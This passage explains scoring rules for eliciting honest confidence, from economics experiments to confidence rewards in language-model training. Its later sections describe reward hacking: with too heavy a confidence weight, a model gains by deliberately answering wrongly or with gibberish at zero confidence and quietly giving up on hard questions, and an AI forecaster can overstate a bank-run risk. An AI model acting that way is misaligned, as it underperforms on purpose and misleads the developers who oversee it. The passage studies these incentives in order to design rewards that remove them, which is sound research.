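The utility function only multiplies the chance of winning by a positive number and adds a constant, so every expected-utility maximiser who wants the prize does best to report q = p. At p = 0.7, an honest report gives a 79% chance of winning, compared with 78.75% for a report of 0.65 and about 77.6% for a report of 0.58.

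*The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009), the working-paper version, extends the proof to anyone who always prefers a higher chance of the prize. It also covers prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat gains and losses differently, provided losing the draw does not feel like a gain, so a small consolation prize could stop the rule from working. The subject must also have a definite probability in mind and combine it correctly with the chances in the draw.

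Edi Karni's mechanism, published in 2009, achieves the same result with a random threshold. The experimenter draws a threshold r between 0 and 1 after the contestant states q. If r is at or below q, the contestant wins the prize if the answer is right. If r is above q, the contestant instead gets a lottery ticket that wins the same prize with chance r. Suppose the true chance is 0.7 and the contestant reports 0.58. If r turns out to be 0.65, the contestant gets a 65% ticket in place of a bet with a 70% chance. Someone who reports 0.8 loses out in the opposite way when r is 0.75, by keeping the 70% bet and missing a 75% ticket. Averaged over all thresholds,

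Chance of winning = pq + (1 − q²)/2

which is highest at q = p. A misreport costs half as much here as under the binarized rule, (q − p)²/2 instead of (q − p)².

Neither method removes hedging if the contestant also receives a cash bonus for a correct answer. Hossain and Okui acknowledge that their rule fails when the subject has a separate stake in the event, and a correctness bonus is such a stake. The condition for the best report is then the same as in Kadane and Winkler's comparison of prizes, so with square-root utility, p = 0.7 and a bonus and prize of 1 each, the best report is again 0.49. It is 0.58 when the score is also paid in cash, so switching only the score to lottery chances makes the hedging worse.

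| How the answer and the confidence pay | Report when p = 0.7 |
|---|---|
| Both in cash, both tasks pay | 0.58 |
| Both in cash, one task pays | 0.65 |
| Answer in cash, confidence in chances of a prize, both tasks pay | 0.49 |
| Answer in cash, confidence in chances of a prize, one task pays | 0.70 |
| Both in chances of the same single prize | 0.70 |

In the last row, the contestant earns lottery tickets for a correct answer and additional tickets for accurate confidence, and all the tickets count towards one prize. No coin toss is needed, because average utility rises linearly with the total number of tickets.

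### Whether people report truthfully under the binarized rule

Hossain and Okui cite a 1999 study by Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink in which payment in lottery chances failed to make subjects behave as if they were neutral to risk, and did worse than cash. In Hossain and Okui's own experiment, however, reports were closer to the true probability under the binarized rule than under a quadratic score paid in cash. They told 153 students at Hokkaido University how many of the 100 balls in an urn were of each colour, and asked for the probability of drawing a particular one. Each student had one paid round under the binarized rule, with a gain of 600 yen or a loss of 200, and one under the quadratic score, with the same expected payment for an honest report. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, obtained the same result when each subject faced only one of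 the rules.

A rule can outperform the quadratic score and still produce many false reports. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this at the University of Pittsburgh in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. In each of ten rounds, the computer selected a red or a blue urn. Students saw the chance of red, such as eight in ten, and only had to repeat that number to report honestly. According to the instructions, the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning the $8 prize.

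Danz and colleagues varied what the students learned about the incentives, with about 60 students in each group. The table gives the share of reports that differed from the chance on the screen.

| Information about the incentives | All reports | Reports when the chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning shown for each possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
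| A description of the draw, without figures | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only the statement that accuracy gives the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Students misreported about twice as often when they could see the exact incentives. In the group with full information, false reports were off by an average of 17 percentage points. Another group began with only the general statement but saw their chances of winning after each round. The share of false reports in this group rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

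The figures on the screen may explain this. At a true chance of 80%, an honest report gives a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. A student who compares only these changes sees a gain of 15 points if the urn is blue and a loss of 5 if it is red. But red is four times as likely, so the overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%. If someone treats the two chances like amounts of money and applies a square root to each, the earlier distortion returns in full, and a belief of 0.70 again leads to a report of 0.65.

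Some students seem to have made this kind of mistake, because the calculator removed the pull towards the middle, though not all the extra false reports. Danz and colleagues attribute roughly 38% of the false reports away from one half to the task itself, 25% to a failure to combine the chances, and 37% to some other feature of the incentives. The students' measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. In a separate test that offered the same pairs of chances without asking for a belief, most participants failed to choose the pair with the highest overall chance.

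These misreports can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on gender and competition in which men had been more confident than women of winning a tournament. When participants weren't shown figures for the incentives, men put their chance of coming first about 15 percentage points higher than women did, after adjusting for performance. When they were shown the figures, the gap fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

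Information about the incentives also increased false reports under the quadratic score, so the results are not a reason to go back to cash. One response is to describe the draw in words. In the version that Danz and colleagues tested, the computer draws two random numbers. The subject wins if the event happens and the report is above the smaller number, or if the event does not happen and the report is below the larger one. The chances of winning are the same as under the binarized rule, and this description did not produce a significant pull towards the middle. However, many subjects probably did not work out the incentives from it, so they may have been honest more because of the experimenter's assurance than because of the payments. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about hiding the figures, because the point of paying subjects is to give them a reason to tell the truth.

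### What the random draw assumes

Paying for one randomly chosen task relies on an assumption about the subject's preferences, which Yaron Azrieli, Christopher Chambers and Paul Healy identified in 2018 and call statewise monotonicity. If a person prefers option a to option b in one task, and option c to option d in another, then the person also prefers a coin toss between a and c to a coin toss between b and d. This can fail when people think about the whole experiment at once, even though it sounds hard to reject.

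Charles Holt raised a version of the problem in 1986. Expected utility theory includes the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with the same chance of some third outcome does not change which is better. Many people's choices violate it. Someone may prefer a sure 3 to an 80% chance of 4, yet prefer a 20% chance of 4 to a 25% chance of 3. Suppose the choice between the sure 3 and the 80% chance of 4 is one of four tasks, and one task is picked at random for payment. Leaving the other tasks aside, the sure 3 becomes a 25% chance of 3, and the gamble becomes a 20% chance of 4. A subject who thinks this way may choose the gamble, even though they would take the sure 3 if this were the only task. A subject who considers each task in isolation would make the same choice in both cases.

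In *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022) investigated how many people think about the tasks together, using ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Their subjects in Rotterdam saw two bags, each with two poker chips. One bag held a red chip and a blue chip, and the other held an unknown mix of the two colours. A winning bet paid €10 on the known bag and €10.20 on the unknown bag, so choosing the known bag meant accepting a smaller prize to avoid unknown odds.

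Of the 84 subjects who chose a colour and made a single choice of bag, 50% picked the known bag. Other subjects chose a bag twice, once for a bet on red and once for a bet on blue, knowing that only one of the bets, drawn at random, would count. Only 25% to 29% of them picked the known bag both times. The random draw removes the ambiguity for a subject who picks the unknown bag for both colours, because that subject has exactly a 50% chance of winning whichever chip comes out. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated the two choices as one problem. Choosing bags at random would also have produced shares of 50% and 25%, but all four combinations of choices would then have been equally common, and they were not.

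In theory, an experimenter might fix this by drawing the paid task before the subject decides and keeping the result sealed. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Experimental elicitation of ambiguity attitude using the random incentive system*, prove that this can restore the right incentives if subjects think of the draw as coming first. Drawing early made little difference in the Rotterdam experiment, where 28.7% picked the known bag twice with an early draw and 25.3% with a late one. In a smaller follow-up during the pandemic, the share was about 11 percentage points lower with a random draw than with a single choice, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.093).

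Ambiguity aversion can also lead people to hedge, even though paying for only one task is supposed to prevent it. Blanco and colleagues found ten students across their experiments who understood that only one task would pay and still chose a combination that looked like a hedge. They wanted to be sure of being right in one of the two tasks. One wrote, "I would rather have a 50% chance of winning either 14 or 16" than rely on a guess about the other player.

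Suppose the quiz contestant thinks the chance that 1932 is right is somewhere between 40% and 80%, and judges each option by its worst case. Calling the answer "right" might win only 40% of the time. Calling it "wrong" wins exactly half the time whatever the true chance, because the contestant is then right in exactly one of the two tasks and a coin decides which one pays. So the contestant calls it "wrong". Blanco and colleagues had no separate measure of ambiguity aversion, so this explanation relies on what the students wrote.

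The same contestant would also distort a numerical confidence. If the only payment is for the confidence score, and it comes in chances of a prize, the safest report is 0.5. If a correctness task offers the same prize and a fair coin decides which task pays, the worst case is always that the answer is wrong as often as possible. The correctness payment therefore lowers the best report to 0.4, even though only one task pays and the size of the prize is fixed.

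A simpler difficulty arises when people forecast their own answers. Statewise monotonicity compares options in tasks that the experimenter has fixed in advance, but a contestant who chooses an answer also chooses the event that the confidence task is about. Paying for one randomly chosen task does not remove this link between the answer and the confidence task.

### The same objective for a model that maximises expected reward

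Suppose a developer applies payment on one task to a language model. With a fixed chance w, the reward is A·c, for correctness alone. Otherwise it is −B(q − c)², for confidence alone. Averaged over the draw, the reward is

wA·c − (1 − w)B(q − c)²

This is the joint reward with λ = wA and k = (1 − w)B. The two are equal for every answer, stated confidence and outcome, so a model that maximises expected reward has the same best behaviour under both. With a fair coin and both parts doubled, as in Blanco and colleagues' experiments, λ and k stay the same. Changing the odds of the draw only changes the ratio of k to λ, which the developer could set directly.

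For such a model, there was no hedging to remove. The draw also doesn't remove distortions unrelated to risk. Take the bridge question with λ = 1 and k = 3, where answering "Unknown" with confidence 0 scored better than answering honestly. With a fair coin, the correctness part is worth 2 and the confidence part has a weight of 6. An honest attempt averages 1.2 when correctness counts and −1.44 when confidence counts, or −0.12 overall. "Unknown" still scores 0, so it is still the better choice.

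Rewarding the model in lottery chances makes no difference either. A developer could replace any reward between 0 and 1 with a draw that gives 1 with probability equal to that reward, and 0 otherwise, without changing the expected reward. Karni's mechanism is a lottery version of the joint reward that Damani and colleagues used. When λ and k both equal 1, the chance of winning under Karni's mechanism is (1 + R)/2 for both right and wrong answers, where R is the joint reward. The binarized rule on its own has no bonus for a correct answer, so "Unknown" with confidence 0 would win the lottery every time.

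The draw does add noise. In the earlier group of four outputs to the bridge question, 1932 was correct. Suppose the developer tosses one coin for the whole group and doubles whichever part of the reward it selects. The table gives each output's reward minus the group average.

| Output | Correctness counts | Confidence counts | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932, confidence 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.585 |
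| 1932, confidence 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.735 |
| 1931, confidence 0.9 | −1.00 | −1.13 | −1.065 |
| "Unknown", confidence 0 | −1.00 | 0.49 | −0.255 |

The last column is exactly what the joint reward gives without a coin toss. But when the toss picks confidence, training favours "Unknown" over both correct answers, and it has to undo this when the toss picks the answer.

Tossing a separate coin for each output also makes individual rewards more variable. For an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right and λ = k = 1, the variance is about 0.35 with the joint reward and about 1.20 with the coin toss. The coin toss therefore needs about three and a half times as many samples to estimate the average reward equally well. Turning the joint reward into a single win-or-lose draw, as Karni's mechanism does, multiplies the variance by about two and a half when both rewards are on the same scale.

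The average updates match exactly when training only subtracts the group's average reward, as in Damani and colleagues' method. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Because that step is non-linear, the coin toss could change the average update as well as its noise.

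## Why a confidence reward can favour a wrong answer

Rewarding only one randomly drawn task does not stop a model from preferring "Unknown" with confidence 0 to an honest attempt when k is too large. Changing the stated confidence cannot remove the penalty p(1 − p) for being unsure, so the model can avoid it only by finding a better answer or by giving one that is certain to be wrong.

### How large the confidence weight can be

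The honest value of an answer, V(p) = λp − kp(1 − p), has the slope

V′(p) = λ − k + 2kp

The slope is smallest at p = 0, where it equals λ − k. If k is no larger than λ, the value rises from p = 0 to p = 1, so an answer that is more likely to be right is always worth more. If k is larger than λ, the value first falls, reaches its lowest point at p = (1 − λ/k)/2, and returns to zero at p = 1 − λ/k. Below this break-even point, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with confidence 0, is worth more than an honest attempt. The table gives the honest value for λ = 1.

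| True chance p | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.003 | −0.045 | −0.093 |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | −0.125 | −0.313 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| 0.75 | 0.563 | 0.375 | 0.188 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Suppose k = 2 and the model's best answer has a 25% chance of being right. If the model gives that answer with 25% confidence, it earns an average of 0.25 for correctness and loses 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375 for confidence, for a total of −0.125. Answering "Unknown" with confidence 0 earns 0. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right, given with 5% confidence, averages −0.045, still more than the best answer earns.

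Damani and colleagues considered this danger when they designed their reward. They prove that with λ and k both at 1, a model earns the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance of being correct as the confidence. They also give a condition that covers any proper score. The printed proof has sign errors in two lines, but the condition is correct and has a short derivation.

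Let f(q) be the total reward for a right answer with confidence q, and g(q) the total reward for a wrong one. The honest value is then

V(p) = p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p)

A small rise in p has two effects. It turns some wrong outcomes into right ones, which adds f(p) − g(p) for each unit of probability, and it also moves the honest report. But under a proper score the honest report is already the best one, so moving it slightly makes no difference to a first approximation. That leaves

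V′(p) = f(p) − g(p)

The value rises wherever a right answer earns a higher reward than a wrong one at the same stated confidence. For the Brier score, the difference between the two rewards is λ + k(2p − 1), which also determined the safe report for the risk-averse contestant. This difference is never negative if k is at most λ. In general, the score's penalty for a right answer must never exceed its penalty for a wrong answer at the same confidence by more than λ.

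If V increases with p everywhere, the model also cannot raise its average reward by combining a less likely answer with a false confidence. An answer with probability p of being correct gets an average reward of at most V(p), whatever confidence the model reports, and V(p) is highest for the most likely answer.

Setting k equal to λ only just satisfies the condition, and it leaves a weak incentive to improve on hard questions. With both at 1, raising the chance of being right from 5% to 15% adds only 0.02 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 when only correctness is rewarded. Raising it from 85% to 95% adds 0.18. Halving k to 0.5 triples the reward gained by going from 5% to 15%, to 0.06.

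Setting k = 2 encourages a model to give up whenever it is less than 50% sure, which some developers might want, but it also gives the model less reason to become more sure. Suppose careful work on a mathematics problem raises the chance of a right answer from 20% to 45%. The honest value rises from −0.12 to −0.045, which is still less than the model would earn by writing "Unknown" without doing any work.

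### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is another strictly proper rule. It gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where ln is the natural logarithm. Both are negative, and the penalty for a confident error has no limit: a wrong answer at 99% costs 4.6, and one at 99.99% costs 9.2. With this score in place of the Brier score, the honest value is

V(p) = λp + k[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

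With λ and k at 1, the same weights that make the Brier version safe, answering 1932 has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073. A certainly wrong answer gets 0, or as close to 0 as the permitted confidences allow. Tan and colleagues put the break-even point at about 0.648, so the model gets more reward from a certainly wrong answer whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

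The slope of V is now λ + k ln[p/(1 − p)]. As p approaches zero, the logarithm falls without limit, so the slope is negative for small enough p, however large λ is. Raising λ, or equivalently lowering k, shrinks the range of p in which the reward favours a wrong answer but never eliminates it. The next table compares the two scores for λ = 1.

| Score | k | Honest value falls until p reaches | Giving up pays below |
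|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | never falls | never |
| Brier | 2 | 25% | 50% |
| Brier | 3 | 33% | 67% |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 27% | 65% |
| Logarithmic | 0.5 | 12% | 31% |
| Logarithmic | 0.2 | 0.7% | 1.8% |

The Brier and logarithmic scores treat very unlikely answers differently. If an answer has a 1% chance of being correct, an honest confidence report loses about 0.0099 on average under the Brier score. A bonus of 1 for a correct answer, worth 0.01 on average, is just enough to offset this. Under the logarithmic score the average penalty is about 0.056, so the bonus would have to be 5.6. It would have to be 7.9 if the chance were 0.1%, and it keeps rising as the chance falls.

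Setting a minimum m on the confidence a model can state solves the problem. The gap in reward between a right and a wrong answer then never falls below λ − k ln[(1 − m)/m], so a finite bonus λ is enough. With a minimum of 1% and k = 1, the bonus has to be at least 4.6. Tan and colleagues let models state a whole number from 0 to 100 and converted it to a probability no lower than 1/202. For λ = 1 they chose k = 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, which is just small enough to keep the gap positive.

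Even without a limit, the flaw hardly matters when k is as small as 0.2. Giving up then gains at most about 0.001 over an honest attempt, and only on questions the model would almost certainly get wrong. At k = 1, giving up gains as much as 0.31, and it beats an honest attempt even on many questions the model would usually get right.

### Questions with few possible answers

So far the model has always had a certainly wrong answer available. To see how much depends on that, take two answers to the same question, with chances a and b of being right, where a is larger and at most one of them can be right. Under the Brier score,

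V(a) − V(b) = (a − b)[λ − k(1 − a − b)]

The worse answer gets a higher reward only when the chance that neither answer is right, 1 − a − b, exceeds λ/k.

On a yes-or-no question, one of the two answers must be right, so the chance that both are wrong is zero and no value of k gives the less likely answer a higher expected reward. Suppose "yes" has a 60% chance of being right. Switching to "no" and reporting 40% doesn't change the expected Brier score, because 0.6 × 0.4 equals 0.4 × 0.6, but it lowers the expected bonus by λ(2p − 1), which is 0.2 when λ = 1. The expected logarithmic score is also the same for both answers.

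The protection no longer holds with four options. Suppose their chances of being right are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and k = 3. Their honest values are −0.32, −0.33, −0.28 and −0.17, so the model does best by choosing the option it thinks least likely. The 10% option leaves the least uncertainty about whether the choice is right, even though none of the options is certainly wrong.

The yes-or-no result also assumes that the model gives only permitted answers. If it can write "perhaps" or leave a blank, and the grader counts that as wrong, then the model has an answer that is certain to be wrong. With k = 3, that answer scores higher on average than an honest "yes" at 60% confidence. A developer can penalize invalid answers when there is a fixed list of valid ones. But on an open question such as the one about the bridge, the model can deliberately give a wrong answer such as 1066, and a grader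 that compares answers with a key cannot distinguish this from an honest mistake.

Grader mistakes only slightly reduce the incentive to give a nonsense answer. If the grader accepted nonsense as correct 2% of the time, then with k = 2, a nonsense answer with an honest confidence of 2% would have an expected reward of about −0.02. That is still well above the −0.125 expected from an honest attempt at a question where the best answer has a 25% chance of being correct.

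### Whether training would find the wrong answer

These calculations identify the behaviour with the highest expected reward, but training can only reinforce outputs that the model produces. In the group of four outputs for the bridge question, the model answered 1932 at confidence 0.6, 1932 at 0.9, 1931 at 0.9, and "Unknown" at 0. With k = 3, these outputs earn 0.52, 0.97, −2.43 and 0 if 1932 is correct. The average is −0.235, so "Unknown" scores above average and becomes more likely, though both correct outputs gain more. If neither year is correct, the average is −1.485, and only "Unknown" and the 0.6 report score above it, "Unknown" by far more. If a model never wrote "Unknown", or any other wrong answer with a low confidence, training would have no such output to reinforce.

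Tan and colleagues describe a strategy in which a model answers as well as it can part of the time and writes gibberish otherwise. If k = 2 and the model's best answer has a 25% chance of being right, always giving that answer with 25% confidence earns an expected reward of −0.125. If the model instead makes a genuine attempt one time in five and always reports 5% confidence, it is right 5% of the time. Its expected reward rises to −0.045, and its confidence is perfectly calibrated. The strategy works even if no single answer has a 5% chance of being right, so a model can exploit any dip in the honest value.

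The model can do better still by reporting 25% confidence for genuine attempts and 0% for gibberish. If one output in five is a genuine attempt, the average reward is 0.2 × (−0.125) = −0.025, and it keeps rising as attempts become rarer. The same would happen if the best answer had a 40% chance of being correct, since that is still below the break-even point of 50%. Each time training reinforces a gibberish output, the average reward therefore rises, and the model can gradually learn to stop making genuine attempts.

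Tan and colleagues warn that developers may not notice when a model gives up on hard questions. Answering wrongly increases the model's reward only on questions below the break-even point, so its accuracy on easier questions can keep improving and raise its overall accuracy. In their experiments with k = 2, a small model gave up entirely on one dataset, partly on another, and hardly at all on two more.

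### People who might fail a test on purpose

Experimenters who ask people to predict their own test results create the same incentive. Suppose a quiz pays $1 for a correct answer and up to $2 for an accurate confidence rating under the quadratic score. A contestant whose best answer has a 25% chance of being right earns about $1.88 on average by giving that answer and reporting 25% confidence. Choosing an obviously wrong option and reporting 0% confidence guarantees $2.

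*Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) opens with a multiple-choice question of this kind as an example. Pęski and Stewart find the same problem in well-known experimental designs, including a 2007 study by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund on gender and competition. Subjects in that study did sums in groups of four and earned a bonus for correctly guessing their own rank. In the part where only the best performer was paid for the sums, someone with little hope of winning could have done badly on purpose, guessed last place and collected the bonus. Other economists have discussed subjects who might fail a test to earn more for predicting the result. These examples show that subjects could gain by doing badly on purpose, but they are not evidence that many do.

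Hiding the belief question until the test is over would remove the temptation, but Pęski and Stewart point out that this is unlikely to work when subjects go through several rounds. It does not work when training a language model, where the same reward applies over many thousands of questions.

Some experimenters have reduced the payment for beliefs instead. In a 2009 study, Jeremy Clark and Lana Friesen recognised that their quadratic score could distort effort and kept its stakes low, which amounts to making k small relative to λ. Others use a random threshold, as in Karni's mechanism. A subject who reports honestly then wins the prize with probability (1 + p²)/2, which rises with p, so the subject gains nothing by failing. In *Managing Self-Confidence* (2011), Mobius, Niederle and colleagues tracked what 656 students believed about their relative performance on an IQ test as they received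 feedback. According to Pęski and Stewart, Mobius and colleagues designed their payment for beliefs to preserve the incentive to do well on the test. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* lists their study among those that pay by a random threshold.

The random threshold is safe only when the confidence refers to the same event as the bonus. Pęski and Stewart imagine a test that asks one four-option question four times and then asks for the chance of getting at least one answer right. Someone who gives a different answer each time is certain to get exactly one right and can truthfully report 100%. Someone who thinks the best option has a 40% chance of being right would average 1.6 correct answers by repeating it, but could truthfully report only 40%. If the reward for confidence is large enough, giving four different answers earns a higher total reward, even though it lowers the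 expected test score.

A similar conflict arises if an experimenter asks subjects how much they expect to improve between two halves of a test, because a subject can increase the improvement by failing the first half on purpose. Pęski and Stewart show that this is not profitable if the test has at least as much weight in the expected payment as the belief question. This condition closely resembles the requirement that λ be at least k.

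### Stating the confidence before the answer

In Damani and colleagues' format, the model writes its answer first and its confidence afterwards. If a developer reverses the order, the model has already fixed its confidence q when it answers, and can only affect whether the answer is right. The gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers is still λ + k(2q − 1). With λ = 1 and k = 2, that is 4q − 1, which is negative for any confidence below 25%. A model that has written 20% gets a reward of −0.28 if it is right and −0.08 if it is wrong, so a wrong answer is rewarded more even if 20% was an honest estimate of its chance of being right. If the model responds to this incentive by answering wrongly, the 20% becomes too high. A calibration measure would show the mismatch, at least until training brought the stated confidence down to 0.

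Once a model has written a confidence above 25%, a right answer earns more than a wrong one. At 40%, a right answer earns 0.28 and a wrong one earns −0.32. If the model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right, the report is accurate and the expected reward is −0.08. But the model could also have written 0 and then answered wrongly, which would have been equally accurate and earned 0. Training that rewards the whole output therefore favours writing 0 and giving a wrong answer.

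If k is at most λ, being right never lowers the reward, whatever confidence q the model has stated. When k = λ, a right answer earns 2kq more than a wrong one, so the difference is zero at q = 0. A model that opens by stating a confidence of 0 therefore earns nothing whether it is right or wrong, and the reward gives it no reason to try to answer correctly. It can learn to stop doing this only if it sometimes states a higher confidence and earns more as a result.

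### Forecasters who can influence the event

The classical theory of scoring rules excludes these cases by assumption. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy's 1956 paper assumes that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. Most later work makes the same assumption.

Without a bonus, an honest forecaster loses p(1 − p) on average under the Brier score, so a forecaster who can influence the event gains by making it more predictable, in either direction. An employee who earns money for predicting whether a product will ship on time might find it easier to delay the product than to help finish it. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) addresses this kind of problem. A model that writes an answer and then a confidence is in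 much the same position as the employee, and the bonus λ makes success worth more than predictable failure.

Publishing a forecast can also change the event it predicts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that publishes an AI system's forecast of a run on a bank. Readers who see a high number withdraw their money. Under their formula for the readers' response, three forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, are honest in the sense that each matches the chance of a run once it is published.

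None of the three honest forecasts has the best expected score. Under the Brier score, forecasts of 10% and 90% each have an expected penalty of 0.09, and 60% has one of 0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the chance of a run to 94.6%, for an expected penalty of only 0.054. The forecaster with the best score therefore overstates the danger and makes a run more likely than any honest forecast would. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild conditions the highest-scoring forecast is almost never an honest one. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the event, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this.

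A model that states its confidence first is in a similar position to the newspaper's forecaster, because the number it writes affects whether a right answer will earn more reward than a wrong one. With k = 2 and a best answer that has a 40% chance of being right, a stated confidence of either 0 or 40% turns out to be accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for events with two outcomes, a suitable score can make the highest-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, if small changes in the forecast have only a limited effect on the event. That condition fails here because the chance of a right answer jumps from 0 to 40% as the stated confidence passes 25%.

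Honesty alone would not be enough, because a model that reports a confidence of 0 and then gives a wrong answer has made an honest forecast, as has one that answers "Unknown" with confidence 0. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that some honest forecasts are better than others, but for a bank run or a stock price it may be hard to say in advance which outcome the forecaster should favour. In question answering, the developer wants the answer to be right and can build that preference into the reward by setting λ at least as large as k.

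## Reward schemes that favour both the best answer and the true confidence

Setting λ at least as large as k makes the Brier-based reward safe, but a developer may want a different penalty, such as one that punishes confident errors more heavily. As before, f(q) is the reward for a right answer with stated confidence q, and g(q) is the reward for a wrong one. In the joint reward, f(q) = λ − k(1 − q)² and g(q) = −kq², but f and g can be any smooth functions, so the advantage of being right can depend on the stated confidence in many ways. Tan and colleagues worked out exactly which pairs are safe, meaning that a model that maximises expected reward has no reason to misstate its confidence or give a worse answer. They call these pairs non-hackable.

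### The conditions for a safe reward

A pair is safe if and only if, for every q between 0 and 1,

(1 − q)·g′(q) = −q·f′(q) and f′(q) ≥ 0,

and, as q approaches zero,

f(0) ≥ g(0)

When a model raises its stated confidence slightly, its reward rises if it is right and falls if it is wrong. The equation fixes the ratio of that loss to that gain. At 75% confidence, the loss must be three times the gain, because a 75% chance of being right means odds of three to one. A model whose true chance is 75% then gains nothing on average by stating a slightly higher or lower confidence. The condition f′(q) ≥ 0 means that extra confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer, and the equation then ensures that it never raises the reward for a wrong one. The condition at zero means that, when stated confidence is zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

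The proof starts from the expected reward, p·f(q) + (1 − p)·g(q). Its slope in q is p·f′(q) + (1 − p)·g′(q), which has to be zero at q = p if honesty is the best policy for every p. That gives the equation. Using it to replace g′ turns the slope into

f′(q)·(p − q)/(1 − q)

If f′ is never negative, the expected reward rises or stays level until q reaches p, then falls or stays level, so the honest report is at least as good as any other. The choice of answer depends on the honest value V, whose slope is again f(p) − g(p). Since f never falls and g never rises, this slope is smallest at p = 0. If f(0) ≥ g(0), V never falls, and a likelier answer is never worth less. If f(0) < g(0), V falls at first, and an answer that is certain to be wrong has a higher expected reward than one with a small chance of being right.

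When f′ is positive everywhere, the honest report is the only best one and a likelier answer is always worth more. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one passes the test only weakly, because its f′ is zero. A penalty equal to the gap between q and the outcome fails the test. Combined with a bonus of 1 for a correct answer, it gives f(q) = q and g(q) = −q, so at 75% the loss from extra confidence equals the gain, when it should be three times as large. For the Brier score, the condition at zero reduces to λ ≥ k. The logarithmic score fails this condition because f falls to minus infinity as q approaches zero.

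Much of this mathematics comes from work on educational testing in the 1960s. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) wanted to mark tests in a way that would lead students to state honestly how sure they were. They derived the necessary and sufficient condition for questions with two possible answers, and gave a method for generating a practically unlimited number of scoring systems. With a small modification, they also covered tests on which students write their own answers. As Tan and colleagues describe that setting, the student gives one or more answers with a confidence for each, and earns a constant bonus if the right answer is among them. The general formulas from 1966 encourage students to report their true confidence, but don't ensure that they give their best answer. Tan and colleagues add the condition at zero, and with it a complete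 list of safe rewards for a single answer.

### Thresholds as bets

A different line of work starts from the decision whether to answer at all. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a threshold t and then giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. With t at 50% a mistake costs 1 point, at 75% it costs 3, and at 90% it costs 9. Answering earns on average

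p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is above t. A model with a 60% chance of being right about the bridge should therefore answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 75%.

Teachers have long used the threshold reward with t = 1/m to correct for guessing on multiple-choice tests with m options, taking off 1/(m − 1) points for a wrong answer. But the most likely of the m options always has at least a 1/m chance of being right, so a student who picks it never loses points on average. Massengill and Shuford (1966) concluded in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing* that none of the usual techniques for discouraging guessing penalised it. The threshold has to be higher than 1/m to penalise guessing.

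A single threshold shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below it. To get a numerical confidence, a developer can apply many thresholds at once. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and a fixed rule treats it as having answered at every threshold up to q and abstained at every higher one. Each threshold works like a bet that the model accepts by stating a high enough confidence.

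Suppose there are three bets, with thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75% and penalties of 1/3, 1 and 3. A model that states 60% accepts the first two bets, and earns 2 if its answer is right and −1.33 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is 60%, that averages 0.67. Stating 80% adds the bet at 75%, which has a negative average reward, and the total drops to 0.07. Stating 30% gives up the bet at 50%, which has a positive average reward, and the total drops to 0.47. Answering "Unknown" with confidence 0 accepts no bets and earns nothing.

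With only three thresholds, every report from 50% to just under 75% earns the same. Spreading the thresholds over the whole range, with weight w(t) at each, makes every misreport costly wherever w is positive:

f(q) = ∫₀^q w(t) dt

g(q) = −∫₀^q w(t)·t/(1 − t) dt

The model does best by accepting exactly the bets with t below p, which means stating q = p. A better answer improves every accepted bet and makes new ones worth accepting, so it can only raise the expected reward for stating the true confidence. A deliberately wrong answer earns at most zero, which the model can also get by declining every bet.

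Tan and colleagues prove that this construction is safe if the weights are never negative and the integral for f is finite. They also prove the converse, that every safe reward is an average of this kind plus two constants, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, with the first at least as large. The difference between the constants is extra weight on being right regardless of confidence, because at a threshold of zero a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The joint reward with λ above k has weights of 2k(1 − t) and an additional λ − k at zero.

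### Two choices of weights

With w(t) = 2(1 − t), the factor 1 − t cancels in the penalty:

f(q) = 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)²

g(q) = −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q²

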